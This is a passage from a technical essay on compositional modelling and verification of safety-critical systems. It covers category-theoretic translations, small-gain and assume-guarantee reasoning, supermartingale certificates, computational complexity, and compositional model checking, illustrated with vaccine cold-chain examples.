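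This works because every reaction belongs to exactly one part and contributes its own term to the sum. It also depends on the rate law. Suppose a reaction takes one *A* and one *B*, and a later connection merges *A* with *B*. The product *AB* in the equation becomes *A*², which is also what mass action gives for a reaction that takes two *A*s. A rate law that counted pairs of different individuals would give *A*(*A* − 1) for the joined network, so deriving the equations after joining the networks would give a different result from deriving them before.

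Baez and Pollard's proof uses Fong's original decorated cospans, so it has the labelling flaw. Baez (2025) repairs the proof. The equations stay the same because renaming a reaction doesn't change its rate.

A second functor keeps only the relation between amounts and flows at the interface when the system is in a steady state. These relations combine exactly, unlike the reachability relations of Petri nets. But we can't determine from them whether a system reaches a steady state, or how it behaves before then. Corfield expects the inexact translations to be useful as well, because the difference between translating the whole system and combining the translations of its parts shows how much of the behaviour appears only once the parts interact.

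A translation can be a functor and still lose what matters for safety. In the rate equation, infections rise from the start, so it can't represent the chance that the outbreak dies out early. In a random model with the same constants, that chance is roughly one in seven, because the three infected people could all recover before passing the disease on very far.

### Time, uncertainty and direction

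Translation gets harder when formalisms treat time differently. Moore machines move in steps, differential equations run in continuous time, and ordinary Petri nets have no clock. Suppose we want to turn the truck and the cold box into machines that update once an hour. The truck's cargo space warms steadily from 10 to 40°C during an hour, and the box starts at 4°C. If we join the equations first, the box warms by about 0.21°C. If we convert each part first and then join them, the box's input stays at 10°C for the whole hour and it warms by only 0.06°C. Sampling every hour is therefore not a functor, and a proof about the converted parts could leave out most of the warming.

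Uncertainty complicates joining models even if they all represent time the same way. Suppose a refrigerator has a 1% chance of being out of order on any given day. If the same 1% of refrigerators are always broken, the chance that a given refrigerator is ever out of order in 100 days is 1%. If each day is independent, it's about 63%. A random history must therefore give more than a separate probability for each day. *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (Wang, 2025) requires histories to include the joint probabilities across days.

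A map from the ordinary clock picks one definite state for each time, so it can't describe a machine whose next state is random. Lynch and colleagues instead use a clock that also generates random data as it runs. Maps from this clock to a machine correspond exactly to the machine's random histories as probability theorists define them. Only the machines can be random in this theory, not the wiring, so a modeller who wants some messages to get lost has to add a machine that loses them.

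The result covers only discrete time. For systems that change continuously and randomly, such as SDCPNs, Lynch and colleagues conjecture what the right clock is, but they write that the foundations "are not yet in place". They also leave open the case where the probabilities themselves are uncertain, because the standard way to represent a set of possible distributions lacks a property their construction needs. The district officer who may override the schedule is an example of this case. Wang's partial answer is to name each unknown choice and let the probabilities depend on it.

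Removing the distinction between inputs and outputs from a model is easier than adding it. Lynch and colleagues describe a translation that sends each machine to the set of its possible histories, and each wiring to a rule about which histories fit together. Connecting systems then means sharing variables. Translating the other way requires someone to decide what causes what. For example, a resistor obeys *V* = *RI*, which doesn't specify which variable is the input. The input is the voltage when the resistor is connected to a voltage source, and the current when it's connected to a current source; the other variable is the output. The same resistor therefore becomes a different lens depending on what it's connected to, and a modeller can't always choose the inputs and outputs in advance.

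### What does category theory add?

An engineer could fairly object that much of this is familiar. People have connected bond graphs through ports since 1959, and any chemist can combine two reaction networks by pooling their reactions. Baez and Pollard's theorem also doesn't give an upper bound on the size of an epidemic.

Baez, one of the field's main advocates, concedes much of this. Open Petri nets with rates have not yet given chemists the new theorems one might hope for. As of 2025, nobody had proved theorems about their dynamics, and few people had tried. Also, many of the best theorems in mathematical chemistry describe a network as a graph whose vertices are combinations of species, such as *S* + *I*, but modellers join networks at individual species, which aren't visible in that graph.

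The main application so far has been software for epidemiology. Baez argues that it has advantages over traditional modelling software. Different experts can write parts of a model separately and join them later. The model is also separate from the method used to extract information from it, so in principle the same model could produce a differential equation for one user and a random simulation for another. And the software can subdivide a model without anyone rewriting it. If we split an epidemic's population into children and adults, infection becomes four transitions, because each group can infect both itself and the other. A program can generate these from the original model and a small description of the age groups.

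The theorems are reusable too, although they are mostly about joining models. A single theorem about structured cospans covers Petri nets, circuits and any other formalism that meets its conditions. Once Lynch and colleagues had found their random clock, they could use an existing theorem to relate the histories of the parts to those of the whole. But errors can also carry over between formalisms, as when the flaw in decorated cospans affected work on several kinds of system.

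I think category theory helps us connect models but not understand what they do. It can show that models of a box, a truck and a dispatcher fit together, and that a translation doesn't depend on the order in which they are assembled, which is useful if thousands of people or AI agents edit the same model. The ten-hour limit for the vaccines still has to come from the physics of heat. The newest part of the theory has also had little practical testing. Baez notes that the epidemiology software doesn't explicitly use double categories of open systems, and Wang calls the use of compositional modelling for safer AI "still hypothetical at this stage".

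## When do guarantees about parts add up to a guarantee about the whole?

The rules for wiring lenses or gluing Petri nets define what the joined model means, but a property proved for one part may fail once that part is connected to others. Some guarantees carry over to the whole, such as the energy bounds of passive systems, but a system built from stable parts can be unstable.

Suppose *x* and *y* are the amounts by which two clinics' orders exceed their usual levels, with time in weeks:

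d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + *ay*

d*y*/d*t* = −*y* + *bx*

If a clinic ignores its neighbour, its excess orders die away. But each clinic orders more when it sees the other ordering more, and *a* and *b* measure how strongly the two clinics react. With *a* = *b* = 0.5, both excesses still die away. With *a* = *b* = 2, a small excess soon nearly triples every week, although each clinic alone is as stable as before.

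If we hold *y* at 1, *x* settles at *a*, so *a* is the first clinic's gain, meaning its long-run response to one unit of input. A disturbance that goes once around the loop comes back multiplied by *ab*, so the successive rounds add up to a finite total if *ab* < 1, which is the small-gain condition. For a disturbance of size 1, the total is 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + …, or about 1.33, when *ab* is 0.25, whereas it grows without limit when *ab* is 4.

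For positive *a* and *b* this condition is exact, but most small-gain conditions are only sufficient, as *Small gain theorems for large scale systems* (2009) notes. With *a* = 2 and *b* = −2, the product of the gains has magnitude 4, yet the system is stable because the second clinic always counteracts the first. A condition based only on the size of the gains can't establish this stability, but a passivity argument can, because the clinics' effects on *x*² + *y*² cancel.

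Checking pairs isn't enough either. If each clinic reacts to every other clinic with a gain of 0.4, two or three clinics are stable together, but four are not. *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* handles larger networks by collecting the gains in a matrix. When the gains are plain numbers and their effects add up, the matrix's largest eigenvalue has to be below 1. It is 0.8 for three clinics and 1.2 for four. *Lyapunov small-gain theorems for networks of not necessarily ISS hybrid systems* (2016) extends the method to parts whose states can also jump.

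### Assumptions and guarantees

For a rule such as "the tank never overflows", computer scientists use assume-guarantee reasoning, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1985. Capucci and Myers rebuild it for Moore machines and their wiring. They attach three yes-or-no conditions to each machine:

- The state predicate φ picks out the safe states.
- The assumption α picks out the inputs that the machine has to cope with.
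- The guarantee γ describes the outputs that other machines can rely on.

The machine has a certificate if, for every state *x* and input *i*,

φ(*x*) and α(*i*) imply φ(*u*(*x*, *i*))

φ(*x*) implies γ(*r*(*x*))

So an allowed input always takes a safe state to another safe state, and the output of a safe state always meets the guarantee.

For example, a pump delivers at most 2 units of water per step to a tank that holds 8 units and drains 2 per step.

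| | Pump | Tank |
|---|---|---|
| State predicate | speed setting is 0, 1 or 2 | level is at most 8 |
| Assumption | none | inflow is at most 2 |
| Guarantee | outflow is at most 2 | level is at most 8 |

If the level is at most 8 before a step, and no more flows in than out, it is at most 8 afterwards.

The wiring needs its own certificate. If α and γ combine the conditions of all the parts, and α′ and γ′ belong to the whole, the wiring has to satisfy

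γ(*o*) and α′(*i*′) imply α(*w*♯(*o*, *i*′))

γ(*o*) implies γ′(*w*(*o*))

In the example, this means checking that "outflow at most 2" implies "inflow at most 2". If someone installs a pump that delivers up to 3 units, the tank's certificate is still correct, but the wiring no longer has a certificate, and a full tank can overflow.

Under the composition rule, if every part has a certificate and the wiring that joins them has one too, then the whole has a certificate. To prove this, suppose every part is in a safe state and the outside input meets α′. Then every output meets its guarantee, so by the wiring's certificate, every part receives an input that its own certificate allows. Each part's next state is therefore also safe.

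The rule also allows loops in which two parts rely on each other. The outputs at one step only help to establish the states at the next, so the reasoning is induction over time and isn't circular. It requires all the parts to start in safe states.

The same check finds a problem with the shared gas tanker in the Ink & Switch model, if we treat the model's average times as firm limits. The customer has to assume that gas arrives within 16.7 hours, but a supplier with two customers can only guarantee delivery within 19 hours, so the wiring has no certificate. Ordering when 19 units are left, instead of 16, would fix this, because 19 units last 19.8 hours.

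A second rule, the substitution rule, transfers certificates from a coarse model to a detailed one. If σ maps the detailed machine to the coarse one, and the coarse machine has a certificate with predicate φ, then the detailed machine has one with predicate φ(σ(*x*)). For example, a detailed model of the tank might also track the water's temperature. If temperature doesn't affect the level, dropping it gives such a map, and the proof that the level stays at or below 8 applies to the detailed model too. But the map has to satisfy the equations for maps between machines exactly, so a coarse model that only over-approximates the detailed one doesn't qualify.

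### Safe systems that the rule can't certify

The composition rule is sound, meaning it never certifies an unsafe system, but it is incomplete because some safe systems have no certificate of this form.

Suppose the tank has no drain, and a controller with one step of memory now runs the pump. At each step, the controller sends 1 unit if the level stored at the previous step is below 7, and otherwise sends nothing. Both the level and the memory start at 0.

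| Step | Level | Remembered level | Units sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The level never exceeds 8, but no pair of separate predicates can prove it. The tank's predicate must allow a level of 8, because the tank reaches it. The controller's predicate must allow a memory of 0, because the controller starts there, and at 0 it sends 1 unit. The tank must therefore accept 1 unit at level 8, so its predicate must also allow 9.

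Separate predicates are too weak here because they allow every combination of an allowed level and an allowed stored level, including a full tank with a stored level of zero, which never occurs. A joint predicate can exclude that case by requiring the tank's level to be at most 8 and at most one unit above the stored level. After any step, the new stored level is the tank's old level, and the tank has gained at most one unit, so its level is still at most one unit above the stored level. The level also stays at or below 8, because the controller sends water only if the stored level is 6 or less, when the tank's level is at most 7 and can rise only to 8.

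With the cut-off at 8 instead of 7, the controller still sends a unit when the level is 8 and its memory holds 7, so the tank overflows. A proof using separate predicates fails for both controllers, so the engineer can't tell from the failed proof which one is dangerous.

*Model Checking in Bits and Pieces* (Namjoshi, 2013) gives a similar example from programming. Several processes share a flag that shows whether a resource is free. A process waits until the flag shows "free", switches it to "busy", uses the resource and switches it back. Two processes never use the resource at once, but even the strongest separate conditions on the processes rule out nothing, so they can't prove this. Adding a shared variable that records which process last took the resource solves the problem. A process is then using the resource exactly when the flag shows "busy" and the variable holds that process's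 number, which can't be true of two processes at once.

Separate conditions do work for the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle in which neighbours at a table share forks and must never eat at the same time. Namjoshi reports a proof for 3,000 philosophers that took about a second. Separate conditions are enough here because each fork already records who holds it. Similarly, a loading bay sign showing the number of the truck in the bay would make the proof easier than a red light showing only that the bay is occupied.

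We can move the memory into the tank's gauge, so that the gauge reports the previous level and the controller is just a rule in the wiring. The level and the memory then belong to one part, so a single predicate can relate them. We assume that no water enters the tank when the gauge shows 7 or more, and the rule ensures this.

Such repairs always exist for systems with finitely many states, but in the worst case each part has to expose its entire internal state, and the proof becomes a proof about the whole system. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) similarly points out that a standard assume-guarantee rule is complete only because the assumption about the other part may be a full copy of that part. The rule saves work only when a much smaller assumption is enough.

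### Lyapunov functions and slack

For differential equations, Capucci and Myers replace yes-or-no predicates with numbers, and "implies" with "is at least as large as", because a yes-or-no predicate can't express how quickly a disturbance dies away. They certify input-to-state stability, which means that initial disturbances fade and small inputs can't push the state far from equilibrium. They mainly treat the local version, which holds near the equilibrium.

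The certificate is a Lyapunov function φ, which is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. It has to satisfy

dφ/d*t* + φ ≤ α(input) + λ(φ)

γ(output) ≤ φ

Here α limits how fast the inputs can raise φ. The slack λ measures how far the system falls short of a standard rate of decay. The system is stable if φ − λ(φ) grows with φ, because φ then falls whenever there is no input.

For the first clinic, take φ₁ = *x*². Its rate of change is −2*x*² + 2*axy*, which is at most −*x*² + *a*²*y*², so the clinic has a certificate with assumption *a*²*y*² and no slack. For the second clinic, φ₂ = *y*² and the assumption is *b*²*x*².

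To join the clinics, we add the Lyapunov functions and the assumptions. The wiring then needs enough slack κ to cover what the clinics send each other:

κ(*x*² + *y*²) ≥ *a*²*y*² + *b*²*x*²

With *a* = *b* = 0.5, a slack of a quarter of the total is enough, so the total still falls. With *a* = *b* = 2, the slack would have to be four times the total, and the certificate correctly fails.

It also fails for *a* = 4 and *b* = 0.2, which would need a slack of 16 times the total, even though *ab* is only 0.8 and the clinics are stable. We can fix this by changing the scale. If we use 0.05*x*² for the first clinic, a slack of 0.8 times the new total is enough. A suitable scale exists exactly when *ab* < 1, which is the small-gain condition. *Small gain theorems for large scale systems* similarly builds a Lyapunov function for a whole network by rescaling the functions of its parts.

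In the example in Capucci and Myers, one stable system feeds a second without a loop, and the wiring needs a slack with κ(γ₁) ≥ α₂. (The paper prints α₁, but its condition for certified wiring requires α₂.) Two stable systems in a row are always stable, but the certificate still depends on the scale. If the second clinic reacts to the first with a gain of 2 and the first does not react to the second, *x*² + *y*² fails because it needs a slack of four times the total, while 5*x*² + *y*² needs only 0.8 times.

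The rule therefore organises a stability proof, but the hard part is still choosing functions and scales that leave enough slack. Capucci and Myers concentrate on the algebra and leave practical implementations to future work.

### Finding the contracts

An assumption and a guarantee together form a contract. *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta, 2020) points out that finding contracts is much harder than using them, especially when parts depend on each other in a loop.

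Suppose two cold rooms share a wall and both should stay within 3°C of 5°C. Every hour, each room keeps half of its deviation from 5°C and picks up a fifth of its neighbour's. The weather and the door together can shift its temperature by up to 0.8°C in either direction. If both contracts limit the deviation to 2°C, it can reach 1 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 2.2°C, so the contracts fail. If both limit it to 3°C, it can reach only 1.5 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.9°C, so they hold. Loosening one room's limit makes its own contract easier to meet but makes its neighbour's harder to meet.

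Ghasemi and colleagues search for such limits automatically in networks of weakly coupled linear systems. They describe contracts so that the correct choices form a convex set, which means any point between two correct choices is also correct. They also define a convex measure of how far a choice is from being correct, so the search can't get stuck at a wrong choice that is only locally best. A small calculation for each part shows which way to adjust the limits. The system may still be safe even if no contract of the chosen form works.

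Software doesn't usually have this convenient geometry. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) studies protocols that keep copies of a database consistent. Its proofs use inductive invariants, which are conditions that hold at the start and remain true after every step, like the joint predicate for the tank and controller. For a protocol used at the database company MongoDB, the proof for the whole system took 1,686 proof steps. Dividing the protocol into three parts reduced the total to 372, with 61, 123 and 188 steps for the individual parts.

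Dardik and Kang still chose the parts and wrote the contracts by hand. An automatic tool failed to find an invariant for the whole protocol and found one for only one of the three parts, so they wrote the other two invariants themselves. They call automating the contracts a significant research problem in its own right.

Sometimes the contracts of the existing parts and the goal for the whole determine what a missing part has to do. The missing part's contract is called the quotient. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) computes quotients for rules about behaviour over time. In its emergency-braking example, a car moves for one more second and has to stop at least 1 m short of the measured position of an obstacle *d* metres away. Its speed must therefore be at most *d* − 1 metres per second. The car's actual speed can differ from the commanded speed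 by up to 0.5 metres per second, so it is enough for the supervisor, which is the missing part, to command at most *d* − 1.5 metres per second. Commands can't be negative, so this is possible only if the obstacle is at least 1.5 m away, and the contract for the whole has to assume that.

The method is sound but not exact. In one small example, it returns a requirement that no system can meet, even though an achievable one exists. The braking example also contains a version of the tank problem. An earlier design relies on the "urgent" and "warning" signals each switching off repeatedly. But the signals could alternate forever so that one is always on, and the car would never move again. Narter and colleagues instead assume that there will always be another moment when both signals are off.

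### Adding up failure probabilities

Real parts sometimes fail to meet their guarantees. If each of 1,000 parts fails with probability at most one in a million, the probability that any of them fails is at most one in a thousand. This follows from the union bound:

P(*A*₁ or *A*₂ or … or *A*ₙ) ≤ P(*A*₁) + P(*A*₂) + … + P(*A*ₙ)

The sum counts an outcome more than once if several parts fail in it, so it can be too high but never too low. This is true even if the failures aren't independent.

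*Chernoff-Hoeffding Inequality and Applications* (2012) shows that assuming independence would hardly improve the bound. In this example, the bound would fall from 0.001 to about 0.0009995. But if a single power line causes every failure, all the parts fail together and the true probability may be only one in a million, which would make the bound a thousand times too high.

Each probability must still be the probability that a part breaks its guarantee while its assumption holds. If the whole system fails, some part broke its guarantee first. All the other parts had met their guarantees until then, so the inputs to that part satisfied its assumption.

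The bound for each part also has to hold for every allowed pattern of inputs, not just on average over typical use. Suppose a refrigerator fails only when people open its door more than 50 times an hour. That normally happens on one day in a million, but a new dispatcher could make it happen every day.

*ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, defines the probability of satisfying a contract as the probability that "the assumption implies the guarantee". A run where the assumption is false therefore counts as a success. If the assumption holds in 1% of runs and the part violates its guarantee in all of those, the contract still scores 99%. A high score therefore doesn't mean the part usually meets its guarantee when the assumption holds, though one minus the score is still the right number to put into the union bound.

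*Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) describes the union bound as an error budget. A health ministry that accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk can divide that risk among the parts however it likes, allowing more for an old generator and less for a new refrigerator.

The bound on the probability of failure also grows with time. *A program logic for union bounds* (2016) gives a proof rule for this in programs: if each round of a loop fails with probability at most β, then *k* rounds fail with probability at most *k*β. If the one-in-a-million figure is per part per day, the bound for 1,000 parts grows by 0.001 every day, so after 1,000 days it reaches 1 and is useless.

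### Certificates for random systems

When the system allows it, a supermartingale keeps the guarantee from weakening each day. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value, such as a gambler's money in an unfavourable game. A supermartingale certificate is a function of the system's state that behaves this way, such as the one Xia and Cosner found for their hopping robot. If the function is never negative and starts at 0.001, the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most 0.001, however long the system runs.

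These functions can be added together. Suppose each of 1,000 parts has a function that starts at one in a million or less and is at least 1 whenever the part is unsafe. The sum starts at one in a thousand or less and is at least 1 whenever any part is unsafe. Expected values add up even if the parts depend on each other, so the sum is also a supermartingale. The probability that any part ever becomes unsafe is therefore at most one in a thousand. If the parts interact, one function may rise on average, provided the others together fall by at least as much.

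Certificates for interacting parts need conditions on how the parts affect each other. *Compositional Controller Synthesis for Interconnected Stochastic Systems with Markovian Switching* (2022) calls a certificate for a single part "useless on its own" for proving the whole system safe.

Constant noise can also make a guarantee over unlimited time impossible. The randomly pushed mass on a spring will eventually move farther than any given distance, so no certificate can guarantee with high probability that it stays within 1 m forever. Researchers then let the certificate's expected value rise slightly at each step and prove a bound only over a limited time, as *From Small-Gain Theory to Compositional Construction of Barrier Certificates* (2021) does.

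*Compositional Design of Safety Controllers for Large-Scale Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Zaker, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to a ring of 1,000 noisy parts whose states also jump. Each part's state is a single number that starts between 0 and 2 and is dangerous between 9 and 10. For three versions of the equations, the paper proves that the system stays safe for 100 steps with probability at least 97.4%, 89.2% and 84.7%. When each part has three neighbours affecting it instead of one, the bounds fall to 96.8%, 84.4% and 84.3%.

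These results use a very weak definition of "unsafe". The system counts as unsafe only if all 1,000 parts are in the dangerous range at the same time, so 999 could be in that range without breaking the rule. The combined certificate can't easily give a stronger result, because it is an average over the parts. In the first version, a single dangerous part might add only about 0.007 to the average, while the certificate allows the average to start as high as 0.0675. The certificate therefore gives no useful bound on the probability that one part fails.

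Supermartingales can also certify claims about the long run, such as "if stock runs low infinitely often, deliveries arrive infinitely often". *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026), which ARIA's programme partly funded, illustrates the difficulty with a casino that lends money. A gambler starts with $1 and bets $1 at a time on a fair coin. While in debt, the gambler uses a coin that wins less than half the time. If that coin wins 45% of the time, a gambler who owes $1 has about an 18% chance of never getting out of debt. The gambler falls into debt again after every recovery, so the debt eventually becomes permanent.

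This happens with probability 1, but the average time until the gambler first falls into debt is infinite. A certificate that falls at a fixed minimum rate on average, like Xia and Cosner's, would imply a finite average time, so it can't prove the claim. Abate and Ichtchenko break long-run claims into simpler ones about entering certain regions of states and staying there. If all the states of a system can be listed, every such claim that is true with probability 1 has a certificate of their kind. For claims with a lower probability, the certificates give bounds arbitrarily close to the true probability.

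Their completeness theorem doesn't help with the tank and its controller, because it concerns a certificate for the whole system, not separate ones for its parts. A certificate can also be hard to find even when one exists. *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (2026) reports that automatic searches succeed substantially more often if the function may sometimes be negative. Capucci and Myers hope to extend assume-guarantee reasoning to these long-run certificates by running each system alongside a small machine that tracks the claim, but they haven't yet worked out the rules for joining them.

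## How do the costs grow as models get larger?

Suppose a cold chain has 20 clinics, each with 10 possible states. Together they have 10²⁰ joint states, and a program that checks a billion of them per second would need about 3,200 years. Checking each clinic separately involves only 200 states in total. A 21st clinic would multiply the number of joint states by ten but add only ten states to the separate checks. Computer scientists call this multiplication "state explosion", and avoiding it is a large part of the appeal of proving things about each part separately.

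The figure of 200 doesn't account for the connections, though. An assume-guarantee proof has to cover each state of a clinic paired with every input the clinic's assumption allows, so the amount of checking depends on which inputs the clinic reacts to.

| Each clinic reacts to | Cases per clinic | Cases for 20 clinics |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10 | 200 |
| one yes-or-no signal | 20 | 400 |
| the exact states of two neighbours | 1,000 | 20,000 |
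| the exact states of all the others | 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |

In the last row, checking one clinic case by case takes as much work as checking the whole chain. But an interface can have many connections and still be narrow. If each clinic orders between 0 and 9 boxes and only the total matters, the other 19 clinics can produce only 172 totals, so each clinic has 10 × 172 = 1,720 cases.

Repeated parts also reduce the work. If the 20 clinics are interchangeable, a Petri net can represent them as 20 tokens in 10 places, which records how many clinics are in each state but not which ones. This leaves about 10 million markings instead of 10²⁰. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) proves that parts in equivalent positions in a network can share a certificate, so a program has to check only one part of each kind.

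Weak connections can even make a guarantee independent of the network's size. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) tracks *V*, the largest value that any part's certificate has at a given step. If the weights with which each part depends on itself and its neighbours add up to at most 1 − ε, then

*V*(*k* + 1) ≤ (1 − ε)*V*(*k*) + ψ*d*

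where *d* is the largest disturbance and ψ measures its effect. In the long run, *V* can't stay above ψ*d*/ε.

Each hour, the cold rooms keep half of their deviation from 5°C, pick up a fifth of each neighbour's, and face disturbances of up to 0.8°C. In a ring, each room has two neighbours, so the weights add up to 0.9 and the deviation is limited to 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8°C. This limit is too high for vaccines, but it is the same for ten rooms as for ten thousand. With three neighbours per room, the weights add up to 1.1 and there is no guarantee, however few rooms there are.

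### The worst cases

Theorists have worked out how much computation the basic questions about these models can require. A problem is "complete" for a given level of computation if some algorithm can solve it within that level and it is as hard as any other problem there.

| Question | Worst case |
|---|---|
| Reachability in a Petri net with at most one token per place | PSPACE-complete: memory grows polynomially with the net, but every known algorithm can take exponential time |
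| Coverability in an ordinary Petri net | EXPSPACE-complete: even the memory can grow exponentially |
| Reachability in an ordinary Petri net | Ackermann-complete |
| Reachability in a general hybrid system | Undecidable: no algorithm always gives a correct answer |

For coverability, adding a fixed number of places can square the length of the shortest route to a bad marking. *Coverability in VASS Revisited* (2023) improves Charles Rackoff's 1978 upper bound on this length and shows that the new bound can't be improved much further.

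The Ackermann function grows much faster. Repeated doubling gives powers of two, and repeating that step gives towers of powers. A tower of five 2s is a number with 19,729 digits. Towers are level 3 of a hierarchy in which each level repeats the one below, and the Ackermann function moves up a level whenever its input increases by one. *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Primitive-Recursive in Fixed Dimension* (2019) proved that the computation needed to decide reachability in vector addition systems, which are equivalent to Petri nets, grows no faster than the Ackermann function. If the number of counters is fixed at *d*, the growth is at most level *d* + 4. *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (Czerwiński and Orlikowski, 2021) showed that the general problem requires computation that grows as fast as the Ackermann function.

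Whether a hybrid system can reach a bad state is undecidable in general. A program with two counters can carry out any computation if it can add one, subtract one and test for zero. A hybrid system can do all three by storing each count *n* as 1/2ⁿ. It halves the number to add one and doubles it to subtract one, and the count is zero exactly when the number is 1. So an algorithm that could always tell whether a hybrid system reaches a bad state could also tell whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. An ordinary Petri net can use a place as a counter, but it can't test for zero, because extra tokens never stop a transition from firing. SDCPNs can test for zero because they include arcs that require an empty place, so they have the same power as hybrid systems even without continuous data if tokens can pile up without limit.

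These results describe the hardest models of each kind, and a real cold chain may be much easier to check. Many safety rules need only coverability. A depot also has a fixed number of trucks and shelves, so its net has finitely many markings and the Ackermann bound doesn't apply. A proof can also avoid the search entirely, as when the weights (1, 1, 1) showed that an epidemic's population stays constant. But the results do rule out a checker that is fast on every model, so an AI dispatcher that may act only on a proof needs a safe fallback for when the checker runs out of time.

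Practical tools are designed to skip most of the states. Suppose ten clinics each repair a refrigerator. The repairs can finish in 3,628,800 different orders, which together pass through 1,024 combinations of finished and unfinished repairs. If no repair affects another and the safety question doesn't depend on their order, partial order reduction lets the checker follow a single order, which has 11 states. Structural reduction simplifies the net before the search starts. Bønneland, Dyhr and colleagues report in *Stubborn Versus Structural Reductions for Petri Nets* that the leading tools in an annual contest for Petri net checkers use both methods.

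### How large a model can be checked in parts?

According to Sobociński, compositional reasoning had little effect on automated reachability checkers until Penrose, the first to exploit the way a Petri net is built from parts. Stephens (2015), in *Compositional specification and reachability checking of net systems*, attributes Penrose's speed partly to storing each result, so that it never has to analyse the same part twice.

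Researchers have handled much larger models when the parts are Markov decision processes. In each state, someone chooses an action, which determines the probabilities of the next states. *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues, 2023) gives each process entrances and exits, and joins the exits of one to the entrances of another. The paper's program, CompMDP, summarises a part by listing what each worthwhile strategy achieves between each entrance and each exit.

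It has to keep several strategies because the best one depends on what comes next. Suppose the first strategy leads to exit 1 with probability 0.2 and exit 2 with probability 0.7, and the second leads to them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2. If the next part reaches the goal with probability 0.8 from exit 1 and 0.3 from exit 2, the first strategy succeeds with probability 0.37 and the second with probability 0.54. If we swap the 0.8 and the 0.3, the first strategy becomes the better one, with probability 0.62 against 0.34.

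Two later methods avoid listing every strategy. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (2024) approximates the set of best trade-offs between exits. In *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching*, Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues (2024) first work out what the later parts require, then look only for strategies that meet those requirements.

| Published | Model | States | Whole model at once | Part by part |
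|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50 batches of network packets | 250,000 | 56–65 seconds | 1–3 seconds |
| 2023 | Patrol of a neighbourhood | 100 million | no answer in 20 minutes | 22 seconds |
| January 2024 | Grid of rooms with one-way doors | 660 million | out of memory | 58–141 seconds |
| January 2024 | Grid of rooms with two-way doors | 3.4 million | 145 seconds | no answer in 15 minutes |
| May 2024 | Grid of rooms with one-way doors | 660 million | out of memory | 273 seconds |
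| May 2024 | Grid of rooms with two-way doors | 3.4 million | 126 seconds | 187 seconds |

The programs ran on ordinary computers with 16 GB of memory. The May figures in the table are for the fastest of three new algorithms. On the one-way grid, the other two timed out and the January method ran out of memory, although it had solved a grid of that size before. The times therefore seem to depend heavily on the settings.

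Much of the speed comes from analysing repeated parts only once. In one version of the patrol, analysing each kind of room once took 21 seconds. When Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues disguised some of the copies, so that the program had to analyse three times as many kinds of part, it took 83 seconds. Dividing a model too finely also slows the analysis. CompMDP solved the packet models in 1 to 3 seconds by treating each batch as a single block, but timed out when it divided the batches into individual states.

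Two-way doors widen each room's interface by adding exits, and they let the patrol go back and forth between rooms. The January method performs poorly on parts with more than three exits. Loops can also magnify small errors. Suppose that, according to a part's summary, each attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.001 and 0.009 and leads to another attempt with probability 0.99. The chance of eventual success is then between 0.1 and 0.9, so an uncertainty of 0.008 grows to 0.8.

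These figures also don't show that the method overcomes state explosion, for a more basic reason. A patrol is in one room at a time, so joining rooms adds their states instead of multiplying them. The largest grid has 62,500 rooms with about 10,600 states each, or about 660 million in total. Twenty clinics with ten states each would have only 200 states if joined this way, compared with 10²⁰ if their states multiplied.

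In a real cold chain, the clinics all operate at once. Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues say their method suits sequential tasks better than parallel systems, which they expect would need much richer summaries. The May 2024 paper leaves parallel systems to future work. The parts of an SDCPN also run in parallel, and Master writes on Manifund that there will still be work to do on checking these nets after ARIA's programme ends in November 2027.

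The speed also relies on rounded arithmetic, which can produce wrong answers. Where Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues could compare their results with exact solutions, the two were very close. Using exact arithmetic throughout made the program up to 100 times slower. Rounding is acceptable in an estimate, but a certificate requires either exact arithmetic or a proof that the rounding errors stay within known limits.

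Verification can take less computation when the question is simpler. *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (van der Vegt, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) examines whether some strategy makes an event recur forever with probability 1, such as a clinic always getting another delivery. The answer depends on which exits from each part of the model a strategy might lead to, not on the exact probabilities. A part with ten exits can still have up to 1,024 sets of possible exits, so listing them all takes exponential time. But an algorithm that starts with a permissive strategy and removes the choices that lead to failure needs only polynomial time.

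### Checking neural certificates

Systems with continuous states have a similar explosion, because the computation required grows with the number of variables. This matters most for neural certificates, in which a neural network serves as the Lyapunov function. The network learns the function from examples, and another program must then prove that it satisfies the required conditions everywhere.

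*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks made of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. Each unit has a boundary where it switches on, and these boundaries divide the state space into pieces. The function is linear within each piece, so the program can check the pieces separately.

Costs grow with the number of pieces. A single layer of 100 units can cut a space with two variables into as many as 5,051 pieces, and a space with ten variables into up to about 19 trillion. Hyperlyve lists the pieces over 150 times faster than competing tools, which allowed it to prove the stability of systems that the best existing verifiers couldn't handle. But if a layer of 100 units reached the maximum number of pieces, a 150-fold speed-up at ten variables would allow only about two more variables in the same time.

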